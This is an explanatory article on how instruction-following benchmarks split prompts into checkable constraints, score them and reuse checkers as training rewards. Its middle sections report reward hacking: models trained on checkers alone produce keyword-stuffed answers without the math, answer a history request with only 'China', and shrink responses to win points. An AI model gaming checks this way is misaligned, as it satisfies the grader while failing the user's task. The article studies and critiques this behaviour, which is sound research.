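# Testing whether language models obey each constraint in a prompt

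## What does it mean to check each constraint in a prompt?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A user gives it a prompt, a text that describes what they want, and the model returns a response. Most prompts contain more than one request. Someone who wants a product description may also specify its length, its tone, a word to leave out and a file format. Each requirement that can be checked separately is a constraint, though some researchers call it an "instruction", "criterion" or "rubric item". Checking each constraint means deciding, yes or no, whether the response meets it, instead of giving the response one overall mark.

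### How models come to follow instructions

A model that predicts the next word well won't necessarily carry out a request. A model trained only on web pages might continue "Write a letter to my landlord" with more writing exercises, since a web page could well continue that way. In instruction tuning, developers correct this by collecting prompts paired with good responses and training the model further on these supervised examples until it tends to produce similar responses.

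Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from the rankings to predict which response people would prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked four to nine outputs at a time. They preferred outputs from a small InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, one labeled good and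 the other bad, so that the good one becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

A ranking doesn't show which requirement a response missed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does record this, because a program checks the response against the constraints and the result is used as the reward. Developers now reuse the programs that grade instruction-following tests as training rewards, as Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIFT*. Test designers therefore hold some material out of training, which may be particular prompts, particular wordings or whole types of constraint. If a model has trained on thousands of word limits, a new prompt with a word limit still tests a familiar type of constraint.

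### One prompt, five constraints

*Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this example prompt: "I have to pick up my son. Write a short SMS to my ..." OpenAI's GPT-4 split it into one background fact, that the user needs to pick up his son, and five constraints.

GPT-4 also wrote two replies. The polite one opens "Dear [Supervisor's Name]," and goes on "could I leave a bit early today to pick up my son?" before it closes with "Thank you for understanding." The casual one begins "Hey, need to pick up my son unexpectedly. Can I head out now?" and ends "Will make up the time tomorrow. Thanks!" GPT-4 wrote the casual reply for an altered prompt, with "Be casual" in place of "Be polite". Against the original prompt, a reader might mark the two like this:

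| Constraint | Polite reply | Casual reply |
|---|---|---|
| The response is a short SMS | met | met |
| It addresses the supervisor | met | met |
| It asks for permission to leave | met | met |
| It is polite | met | missed |
| It has no more than 20 words | met (19 words) | met (20 words) |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. "Hey" names nobody, so a strict reader could fail the casual reply on the second row. In some workplaces, "Thanks!" is polite enough.

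Researchers call the original prompt a seed instruction. The "Be casual" version is an instruction variant, a copy of the seed with one small change. The casual reply satisfies all five of the variant's constraints but only four of the seed's, so a model that overlooks the changed word fails exactly one constraint.

Verdicts are commonly combined into one of two scores. The constraint-level score is the share of all constraints in the test that are satisfied. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which every constraint is satisfied. If the two replies above answered two prompts and made up the whole test, the constraint-level score would be 9 out of 10, or 90%, and the prompt-level score would be 1 out of 2, or 50%. Papers sometimes use the same name for different scores. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls each constraint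 an instruction, so its "instruction-level" accuracy is the constraint-level score. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "instruction-level accuracy" to mean the prompt-level score.

### Kinds of constraint

A short program can count the words in an SMS. Such a program is called a checker, and a constraint it can settle is a verifiable constraint. Politeness is a semantic constraint, which needs a reader's judgment. The reader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether a response satisfies a constraint or to rate its quality. Zhou and colleagues tested only verifiable constraints because requests such as "write with a funny tone" have no clear standard. In the SMS example, only the word limit is plainly verifiable. A program could check politeness by searching for "please" and "thank you", but it would accept a rude message that contained both.

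It is uncertain what share of the constraints people use in practice can be verified objectively. In *We Need Structured Output*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 51 professionals at a large technology company, who described 134 cases in which they wanted to constrain a model's output. Roughly 83% of the cases concerned format, choosing from a fixed list or length, though this total counts some cases twice. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, cite the survey to support the statement that over 80% of the constraints in developers' prompts are objectively verifiable. The survey is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the respondents all worked at one company and chose the cases themselves.

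All five constraints in the SMS example are explicit, but a prompt can also imply constraints it doesn't state. A reply that gave a dentist's appointment as the excuse would satisfy all five, because the son appears only in the background fact, which isn't graded, but no parent would want to send it. Models often guess such expectations, though unevenly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, where users would want to hear about visas. They then left some of the requirements out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a weather warning, the figure was 22.9%.

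Missing an unstated requirement can do more harm when a model can act as well as write. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) give the request "Delete old documents to free up space", which any reasonable user would take to exclude active projects and files without a backup. The best of 16 models met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of 205 simulated scenarios. This result doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers discarded every scenario that all of their leading models passed. Worked examples in a prompt can also convey constraints, and *AGENTIF* (2025) lists these as a separate category. In each of these cases, a tester has to write the requirement down before anyone can check it, and the user's words alone don't settle whether it belongs on the list.

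Constraints also differ in how much of the response they cover. The word limit applies to the whole SMS, while a request to open with the supervisor's name would apply to the first few words. Wen and colleagues describe a constraint by its scope (the part of the response it governs), its target (what is measured there) and its range (the values allowed). A prompt in Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), *INFOBENCH*, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews followed by a two-sentence summary. Counting the sentences in the whole response can't show whether either requirement is met, and a single two-sentence review is enough for a "no" on the first.

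A checker that ignores scope can pass a response that breaks the constraint. Mao and Chen describe a financial report whose Highlights subsection must mention "YoY" (year on year). A program that searches the whole response will pass any report containing those letters, even one with no Highlights subsection.

### Exactly twenty words, or at most twenty?

The user wrote "In 20 words", but GPT-4 turned this into "no more than 20 words" when it split the prompt, and every verdict on length in the table depends on that choice. In the scheme of Wen and colleagues, both readings have the same scope and target, but the range is either up to 20 words or exactly 20. If it is exactly 20, the polite reply fails the length constraint because it has 19 words. The same two replies then satisfy four of the five constraints each, so the constraint-level score drops from 90% to 80% and the prompt-level score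 from 50% to zero.

Neither reading is wrong. Test designers usually avoid the ambiguity by stating in the prompt how to read the number. Zhou and colleagues write "at least", "around" or "at most" before it, and Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, say in every version of their prompts that the count must be exact. Ordinary users are less careful and may intend neither reading. Most of the professionals surveyed by Liu and colleagues wanted an exact match on format but only an approximate one on length, so "about 20 words" is also a reasonable reading.

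Checking a word limit also requires deciding what counts as a word and which text to count. Zhan and colleagues split the text at spaces and count everything the model returns. By that rule, the placeholder "[Supervisor's Name]" is two words, and replacing it with "Dr Anna Lopez" brings the polite reply to exactly 20. If the model had introduced its draft with "Sure! Here is a message you could send:", those eight words would have counted too, even though the supervisor would never have seen them, and the reply would have broken the limit under either reading.

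A response's score also depends on how the prompt is split into constraints. The aim is usually to make each constraint atomic, which *CFBench* (2024) defines as the smallest unit of description or constraint in the instruction. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an atomic instruction cannot be partially fulfilled and contains no parts that a model could fulfill separately. GPT-4's "Write a short SMS" does not meet the stricter definition, because a response can be an SMS without being short. Splitting it in two raises the number of constraints in the prompt from five to six. The casual reply satisfies five of the six, so its score rises from 80% to 83%. For their harder prompts, Qin and colleagues had one expert split the prompt and another check the result, with revisions until both agreed that the parts were atomic and clear.

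When a constraint is ambiguous, the checker has to follow one reading, and the sensible choice depends on the consequences of an error. *ContextCov* (2026) deals with programs that enforce written rules on coding agents, which are models that write and run software. For the rule "Use pnpm" (pnpm is a tool for installing software packages), its enforcement program blocks three rival tools everywhere, even though a human reader might take the rule more narrowly. The paper justifies this strict reading on the grounds that a developer can override a false alarm, while a missed violation goes unnoticed. In a test of models, however, an overly strict reading marks a model down for a response that the user would have accepted.

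### From preferences to separate verdicts

Early evaluation mostly relied on people choosing which of two responses they liked better. This was the main measure for InstructGPT, alongside a quality rating from 1 to 7. Ouyang and colleagues also had their contractors mark whether a response satisfied the constraint given in the prompt, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." But the contractors gave each response only one such mark, however many constraints the prompt contained. Tests built around separate constraints, including IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench, appeared from late 2023.

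One argument for grading each constraint separately is that people agree more on narrower questions. Qin and colleagues had three experts grade the same responses to 50 prompts, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with a yes or no for each constraint. The researchers converted both sets of grades into judgments of which of two models had done better. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.284 with overall marks and 0.532 with separate verdicts. The experts always gave the separate verdicts second, when they already knew the responses, which may account for part of the gap.

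The other argument is that breaking a single constraint can make an output unusable. One professional in the survey by Liu and colleagues wanted output of at most 100 characters, so that it would be a valid title for YouTube Shorts, the site's short-video format. A title of 104 characters could be accurate, funny and better than every rival in a side-by-side comparison, but the professional still couldn't use it. An overall mark of 4 out of 5 wouldn't show that the title was too long.

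Developers face this problem at scale because their software passes a model's output to other software without anyone reading it first. Mao and Chen collected 1,232 prompt templates from open-source applications and found that constraints made up 46.4% of the text on average. Respondents to the survey described requesting several responses and checking them until they found a valid one, or writing extra code to repair the output. If each constraint is checked separately, that code can reject the 104-character title for its length alone and have the model shorten it without changing anything else.

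## How does obeying every constraint differ from giving a good answer?

Compliance is the extent to which a response satisfies its constraints, while quality is how well it serves the person who asked. A well-written response can be unusable because it breaks a single constraint, as the 104-character title was. A response can also satisfy every constraint that a tester thought to check without doing what the user asked. Judges that assess only overall quality often miss broken constraints, and models rewarded only for compliance can stop answering the question.

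### Polished answers that disobey

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested whether good writing misleads LLM judges about which response follows an instruction. Their test, LLMBar, has 419 instructions, each paired with one response that follows it and one that doesn't, and the judge has to pick the one that does. The researchers took 100 of the pairs from existing collections of human preferences and edited them until one response was objectively right. They built the other 319, the adversarial set, so that the response that doesn't follow the instruction would tend to look better.

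For the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar one from the same dataset that asked for something different. A weak model answered the first instruction. The other response answered the second and usually came from a stronger model, so it tended to be better written but didn't do what the first instruction asked. Four versions of a ChatGPT judge then compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand.

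People found the choice easy, and two experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs. GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones, where guessing would give 50%. Judges based on ChatGPT and Llama 2 did little better than guessing, and often worse, though the filtering had put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. Two reward models like those used in RLHF were correct 31.1% and 38.0% of the time. They gave the higher rating to the response that didn't follow the instructions about two times in three, so a language model trained on their ratings could learn to write well but follow instructions less closely.

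Better prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs. It reached 80.8% when the prompt told it to put honest execution of the instruction first, and 82.8% when it also wrote its own criteria and a sample answer before judging. But asking it to reason before judging lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning was often even more biased toward the polished response.

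Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that newer judges score close to the top of LLMBar's scale. LLMBar is also easy in one respect, because many of its disobedient responses answer a different request altogether, which is much easier to notice than a word limit exceeded by four words.

Wen and colleagues gave judges a harder task, with 842 instructions and about seven responses to each. Human annotators or programs first checked each response against every constraint separately. One response counted as better than another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. All the responses to an instruction came from the same model, and the annotators removed pairs in which the less compliant response was better written. Good writing therefore can't explain most of the judges' mistakes on this test, and the judges also failed to notice when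 a response left out something the instruction required.

The researchers used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each judge's ranking of responses matched the human ranking. Each judge ranked the responses once by marking every constraint on a list and once by comparing whole responses in pairs. GPT-5-mini scored 0.519 with the list and 0.456 without it. The gap was wider for weaker models. Without the list, GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.270 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.238 to 0.054. Dedicated reward models, which can only give an overall verdict, all scored below 0.14. Constraint-by-constraint grading helps largely because the judge no longer has to find the constraints in a long prompt. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, still reached only 0.609 with the list, against 0.755 for people.

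### When the constraint makes the answer worse

Some constraints can't be satisfied without giving up quality. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, discuss a prompt that asks for a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Suppose the text reports that a city has closed the Mill Street bridge until March because its girders are corroded. A compliant summary might be "A bridge closed downtown; engineers found girders heavily impaired." This omits the bridge's name and the date, and it adds "downtown" and "engineers", which weren't in the report, only because the sentence needed a D and an E.

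A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, another of their examples, has the same problem. It can use "the" once and "mascarpone" once, so the later steps become hard to follow. A user who asks for such a recipe presumably accepts some loss, but the prompt doesn't specify how much. Pyatkin and colleagues manually checked the prompts in IFBench, their test of unfamiliar constraints, to avoid cases where a model couldn't fulfill both the task and the constraint, but milder conflicts remained.

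Models resolve these conflicts differently. The researchers compared four existing models' compliance on IFBench with the quality scores an LLM judge gave their responses. Compliance and quality tended to rise together most for Tülu 3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their relationship was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which suggests that this model puts the constraint ahead of the task.

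### What happens when only the checkers give rewards

Training can push a model much further in that direction. Pyatkin and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO and trained it further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, programs checked the constraints, and training made higher-reward responses more likely. The reward did not depend on whether a response did the task.

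To see how the training affected quality, the researchers deleted the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate, from 1 to 10, how well each response answered the rest of the prompt. The trained model satisfied more constraints, but the model's responses from before the training got higher ratings on both IFBench and IFEval, the older test by Zhou and colleagues.

This comparison is hard to interpret because removing the constraint also removes the reason for a strange response. A judge that isn't shown the alphabet rule sees only an awkward sentence about a bridge. Some of the drop in ratings may therefore come from awkwardness that the rule makes unavoidable, rather than from the model neglecting the task.

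AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's responses to general requests with those of a reference model. It gives cleaner evidence because odd constraints aren't the main difficulty. After the training, the Tülu model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores fell much less on school mathematics (GSM8K, from 84.3 to 83.2) and general knowledge (MMLU, from 68.7 to 66.4). The model had kept most of what it knew but had become worse at giving answers that a judge would prefer. A Qwen2.5 model given similar training without prior instruction tuning scored 87.8 on IFEval and just 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, though the lack of instruction tuning accounts for much of that low score.

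One response from this work has become a vivid example of the problem. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan price cut sells another 25 pots. The user asks which cut gives the highest daily profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt adds four constraints:

- use the word "interview" at least five times
- write at least 972 words
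- include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"
- highlight at least six sections

The model's output consists of those five words in bold, over and over. It contains no price or calculation, and including them would not have raised the reward from the checkers.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Minimum lengths and required words encourage padding, as in the flower-shop answer, while upper limits encourage saying almost nothing. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on IFTrain, the set of checkable training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. They later asked it for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution and told it to use no word more than four times. It answered only "China" and received full marks.

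Less extreme changes can also make answers worse. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on IFTrain and then gave them competition mathematics problems. As training went on, one model shifted from working step by step to stating an answer immediately, and "Answer" became the most likely first word of its response. It also solved fewer problems, even with 32 attempts at each.

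The trained models had kept at least some of their ability to work through a problem. When the researchers forced them to begin with a step-by-step opening, they solved more problems without further training. The models may have stopped writing derivations because a checker that tests only constraints doesn't reward them. Each training setup was run only once, so it's unclear how much these results would vary between runs.

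### Adding a reward for quality

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a second opinion. A reward model scored each response for general quality, and this score adjusted the reward from the checkers. If V is the checkers' reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

| Case | Final reward |
|---|---|
| V is above 0 and S is above 7 | V + 1 |
| V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower | V − 0.5 |
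| V is 0 or lower | V |

The value 7 was chosen because it was close to the reward model's average score. The adjustment applies only to responses that have already received some credit from the checkers, so writing well can't make up for disobeying every constraint.

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, worth 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise. A good answer that complies earns 2. A keyword-stuffed answer that complies earns 0.5, assuming that the reward model gives it a low score, so it still beats an excellent answer that misses the constraint, which earns 0. With several constraints, a good response that misses one can beat a poor response that satisfies them all. If there are three constraints worth 1 each, the poor response earns 2.5, while a good response that satisfies two earns 3.

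The combined reward brought back most of the lost quality, but at a considerable cost in compliance:

| Tülu 3 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with the combined reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with checkers alone lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points, and training with the combined reward recovered 10.3 of them. But the combined reward kept fewer than half of the points that checkers alone had gained on IFEval, and only about a quarter of those gained on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call combining the two kinds of reward a good solution, which seems generous for the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench. The comparison is also inexact, because the combined run used 8 responses per prompt and their standard setup used 16.

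### Putting the task inside the score

Goldstein and colleagues object that a general reward model's score doesn't show whether a response followed the prompt. It is a single score for overall quality, so it could reflect the treatment of the subject, the style or the effect of the constraints. They propose expressing the task itself as constraints too.

Each task in the LIFT project asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and sets requirements for particular sections. In a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must trace the event back to its first official tournament, be in German, and use the word "tournament" at least three times. A program checks the language and how often the word appears, and an LLM judge decides whether the section covers the history.

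For tasks with an outline, following the outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%. A model that copied the headings and wrote nothing useful beneath them would therefore earn very little. But the 90% covers word counts, languages and emoji as well as content, so a section stuffed with "tournament" could still earn points for the checks that a program makes. Unlike the flower-shop answer, it couldn't earn all of them.

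The same scoring serves as the reward in LIFT-Train, the project's training set. Goldstein and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on it and another on IFTrain. After 180 training steps, the scores out of 100 were:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
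| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set helped most on the tests that resembled it. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench don't closely resemble either set, and they include requirements about content. IFTrain slightly lowered scores on these two tests, while LIFT-Train slightly raised them. Goldstein and colleagues take this as a sign of more reward hacking under IFTrain, but the changes are all smaller than two points and have no reported margins of error. They're weak evidence that LIFT-Train makes a model better at following instructions in general.

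Response lengths are more convincing evidence. On prompts kept out of training, the median response of the model trained on IFTrain shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of its responses had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. The model trained on LIFT-Train had no such responses at any point, and its median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

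Part of this difference comes from the tasks, because a document with several sections can't be 18 words long. The researchers therefore also trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines. Its prompts look much like IFTrain's, but its reward still includes content. Responses didn't collapse there either. The researchers acknowledge that the topics still differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the content requirements. It also doesn't test their objection to the combined reward, because their IFTrain run used only the checkers. These results don't show whether content constraints work better than a reward model that scores general quality.

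A program that counts words gives the same result every time, but checking a content requirement such as "covers the history" takes an LLM judge, whose verdicts may vary. A model in training could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### One score or two?

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for separating compliance from accuracy. "A model can be accurate but non-compliant, or compliant but inaccurate," they write. They criticize InFoBench, the test by Qin and colleagues, for using task-specific constraints. When a model fails one, a tester can't easily tell whether it ignored the instruction or couldn't do the task. Their own test, MOSAIC, applies constraints from a single list of 21 to several kinds of writing, such as marketing emails and internal memos. Because the constraints stay the same while the task changes, a tester can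 compare how often models satisfy each one.

Obeying constraints and giving a good answer overlap. MOSAIC's list includes short paragraphs and required keywords, but also accurate product features, evidence for every significant claim and a text that addresses its readers' main question. A marketing email that failed on all of these would be a bad email. Goldstein and colleagues nevertheless describe MOSAIC's constraints as limited to format, style and structure, and complain that the test doesn't check whether a response includes the required content. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a constraint, since almost any part of a task can be written as one.

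The better choice depends on what the score is for. Separate scores are more useful for diagnosis because they show a developer whether a model's emails are badly written or in the wrong format, and these problems need different fixes. In training, it is risky to reward a model only for obeying constraints and not for doing the task, as "China" and the flower-shop answer show. Someone who wants to use the output needs to know how often a response is both good and compliant, which two separate averages don't show.

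Wei and colleagues checked whether responses to MathIF, a set of mathematics problems with added constraints, had the right answer and satisfied every constraint. Constraint training on IFTrain raised the share of a model's responses that satisfied every constraint from 25.0% to 43.1%, and the share that were correct from 35.9% to 37.7%. The share that did both rose from 9.4% to only 14.8%, close to the 16% expected if correctness and compliance were independent. Mathematics training raised correctness to 47.2% but barely changed compliance, so only 11.8% of responses did both. Constraint training therefore produced more usable responses than mathematics training, but about 85% still had a wrong answer or broke a constraint.

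## How do the main tests turn a response into separate verdicts and a score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the responses. Benchmarks for constraint-following differ in who or what decides whether a response meets each constraint, and in how they combine the verdicts into a score. The same verdicts can produce a score of 80% under one scoring rule and zero under another. Researchers developed most of the judging and scoring methods in 2023 and 2024, and newer benchmarks still use them.

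### Grading with programs

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google released in November 2023, relies entirely on checkers. Each of its 541 prompts has one to three constraints, drawn from 25 verifiable types. Some types concern length or keywords, while others ban commas or require a title in double angle brackets or two different responses separated by six asterisks.

To build the prompts, the researchers first attached randomly chosen constraints to a basic request such as "write an essay". Random choice can produce conflicts, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to identify illogical prompts and removed them. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, since a test with a single phrasing might only show that a model can handle that phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

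In one finished prompt, the model must name the builder of the first artificial ice rink, with its location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in one short line. But the checker only counts words, so "I don't know" would also pass.

As a safeguard, *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centric models, scores a response zero if it is incoherent, in the wrong language or excessively repetitive, however many constraints it satisfies. Under this rule, the flower-shop answer should score zero, but "I don't know" should not.

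### Strict and loose scoring

Formatting can make a checker fail a response that a person would pass. Suppose a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts "I do like the cake" in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type prevent an exact match.

Zhou and colleagues therefore score each response in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response and counts the constraint as met if any version meets it. The versions cover every combination of three edits, including no edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic type, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line.

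If the model put "Sure! Here is a message you could send:" on a line above the polite SMS, loose scoring would delete that line and bring the response back under the 20-word limit, which seems fair. But if the model wrote a 24-word SMS with "Thank you for understanding" as its last line, loose scoring would delete those four words and pass a message that is too long. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

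With two ways of checking and two ways of counting, IFEval produces four scores (in %):

| Model (2023) | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Constraint-level, strict | Constraint-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |

Later papers often report only one score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses the prompt-level strict score, *When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses the constraint-level loose score, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the average of all four scores. Under these conventions, GPT-4's responses would score 76.9, 85.4 and 81.3, respectively. An eight-point gap between two models in different papers may therefore come entirely from the choice of score.

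### Turning a prompt into yes/no questions

InFoBench, by Qin and colleagues, also covers semantic constraints. It turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions that a person or an LLM judge answers. The benchmark has 500 prompts and 2,250 questions. About half the prompts, the Easy Set, come from an earlier collection and average 2.7 questions each. Experts wrote the rest, the Hard Set, which covers 72 subject areas and averages 6.3 questions per prompt.

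InFoBench uses eight questions to grade a response to the prompt for ten hotel reviews. One is whether the text includes hotel reviews. Others are whether five reviews are positive and five negative, and whether each begins with "CUSTOMER" and a number. InFoBench therefore grades whether the response does the task as well as whether it meets the constraints, while IFEval grades only the constraints.

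GPT-4 answers the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in context. For 50 prompts and five models, this took an hour and cost $19.40. Three experts needed a total of 24 hours of work, at an estimated cost of $1,416.

Qin and colleagues call their total the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR. Let mᵢ be the number of questions for prompt i, and let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to its question j is yes and 0 if it is no. Then

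DRFR = (Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ mᵢ)

where Σ means "add up". This is the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions, or in other words the constraint-level score. The prompt-level score for N prompts uses the same verdicts:

Prompt-level score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here Π means "multiply together". A single zero makes the product zero, so a prompt adds 1 to the sum only if the response satisfies every constraint.

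DRFR pools all the questions, which gives prompts with more questions more influence. The Hard Set contains half of InFoBench's prompts but 69% of its questions. Claude 2.1 satisfied 82.9% of the constraints in the Easy Set and 87.9% in the Hard Set, while Llama 2 70B satisfied 89.6% and 82.1%. Claude therefore leads by 86.4% to 84.4% on the pooled score, but Llama would lead by 85.9% to 85.4% if the two sets were weighted equally.

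*CFBench* instead calculates the share of constraints satisfied in each prompt and then averages the shares, so a prompt with two constraints counts as much as one with ten. Suppose a model satisfies both constraints in a short prompt and four of eight in a long one. Averaging the two shares, 100% and 50%, gives 75%, while pooling all ten constraints gives 60%.

### Adding one constraint at a time

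*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple request and adds constraints one at a time, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, and for five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. The benchmark has 820 prompts. Programs grade those that have a definite answer, and an LLM judge grades most of the others. The judge sees every earlier level of the prompt and the final one, which helps it identify what each level added.

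FollowBench reports three measures:

- The hard satisfaction rate is the prompt-level score at a given level, counting only the added constraints.
- The soft satisfaction rate is the constraint-level score at that level, counted in the same way.
- Consistent satisfaction levels are the number of levels in a row, starting from level 1, that a model passes in full, averaged over the original requests.

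The hard and soft rates are identical at level 1, where there is only one constraint. At level 5, GPT-4 had a hard rate of 61.9% and a soft rate of 72.3%.

A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the film request but fails level 3 scores 2 for consistent satisfaction levels, because passes after the first failure don't count. GPT-4 averaged 3.3, the best of 13 models, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that it could follow at most about three added constraints.

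Their own data make this reading doubtful. When GPT-4 failed at one level, it also failed at later levels in only 42.2% of cases, so the first failure often doesn't mark the model's limit. The levels aren't always comparable either. In the category that tests whether a model can follow worked examples, each new level adds a misleading example instead of another requirement.

### When one constraint depends on another

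Most of these prompts join their constraints with "and", but some requests have more structure. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, which has 1,150 prompts and 5,306 yes/no questions. It includes four ways of combining constraints:

- "And" applies several constraints at once, as in a summary that must use bullet points and stay within 100 words.
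- A chain sets tasks in order. For example, the response must give the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then describe its background, then summarize its impact.
- A selection makes the constraints depend on a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise.
- Nesting puts one of these structures inside another, for example a second condition within one branch of a selection.

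A word limit in a chain of tasks might apply to only one of them. So for questions that a program can answer, a language model first extracts the relevant part of the response, and the program then checks it. An LLM judge answers the remaining questions directly.

If the answer to one question is no, the answer to every question that depends on it also becomes no. In a chain, the questions about each task depend on those about the previous task. In a selection, the questions about a branch depend on whether the model chose the right branch.

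Suppose a prompt asks for a description in English only if a painting contains an animal, and sets three other requirements for the description. A model describes the *Mona Lisa*, which contains no animal, in English and meets the other three requirements. Ordinary counting would give the response 3 out of 4, but the dependency rule gives it 0 out of 4 because the other three requirements count only if the language is correct. This is sensible if the user can't read English.

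The rule can be too harsh for a chain. Assuming one question per task, a response that leaves out the year but covers the painting's background and impact well would get 0 out of 3, even though explaining the impact doesn't require the year. But some evidence supports the rule overall. When Wen and colleagues compared 500 pairs of responses, the scores' agreement with human preferences was 0.614 with the rule and 0.574 without it.

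GPT-4 scored 0.881 on prompts that used only "and", 0.766 on chains, 0.765 on selections and 0.675 on prompts with both a chain and a selection. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since the dependency rule can turn a yes into a no only in prompts with a chain or a selection. GPT-4's overall score was 0.800, which Wen and colleagues describe as failing 20% of complex instructions. But the score is calculated over questions, and the average prompt has 4.6 questions, so the share of prompts with at least one failure is probably higher than 20%.

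A model can also choose the right branch by luck. In about 70% of the prompts with two branches, the annotators had made the first branch correct, so a model that always followed the first branch would have done well. The researchers added versions with altered conditions to balance how often each branch was correct. In a separate test, a model got credit only if it answered every version of a prompt correctly. GPT-4 did so for just 14.9% of the groups of versions with nested selections.

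### Grading the end of a conversation

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies yes/no grading to conversations as well as single requests. Human experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and up to 20 grading criteria for each. Each expert wrote the criteria for their own prompts, so that the criteria would match what the prompts were meant to say, and other people then reviewed them.

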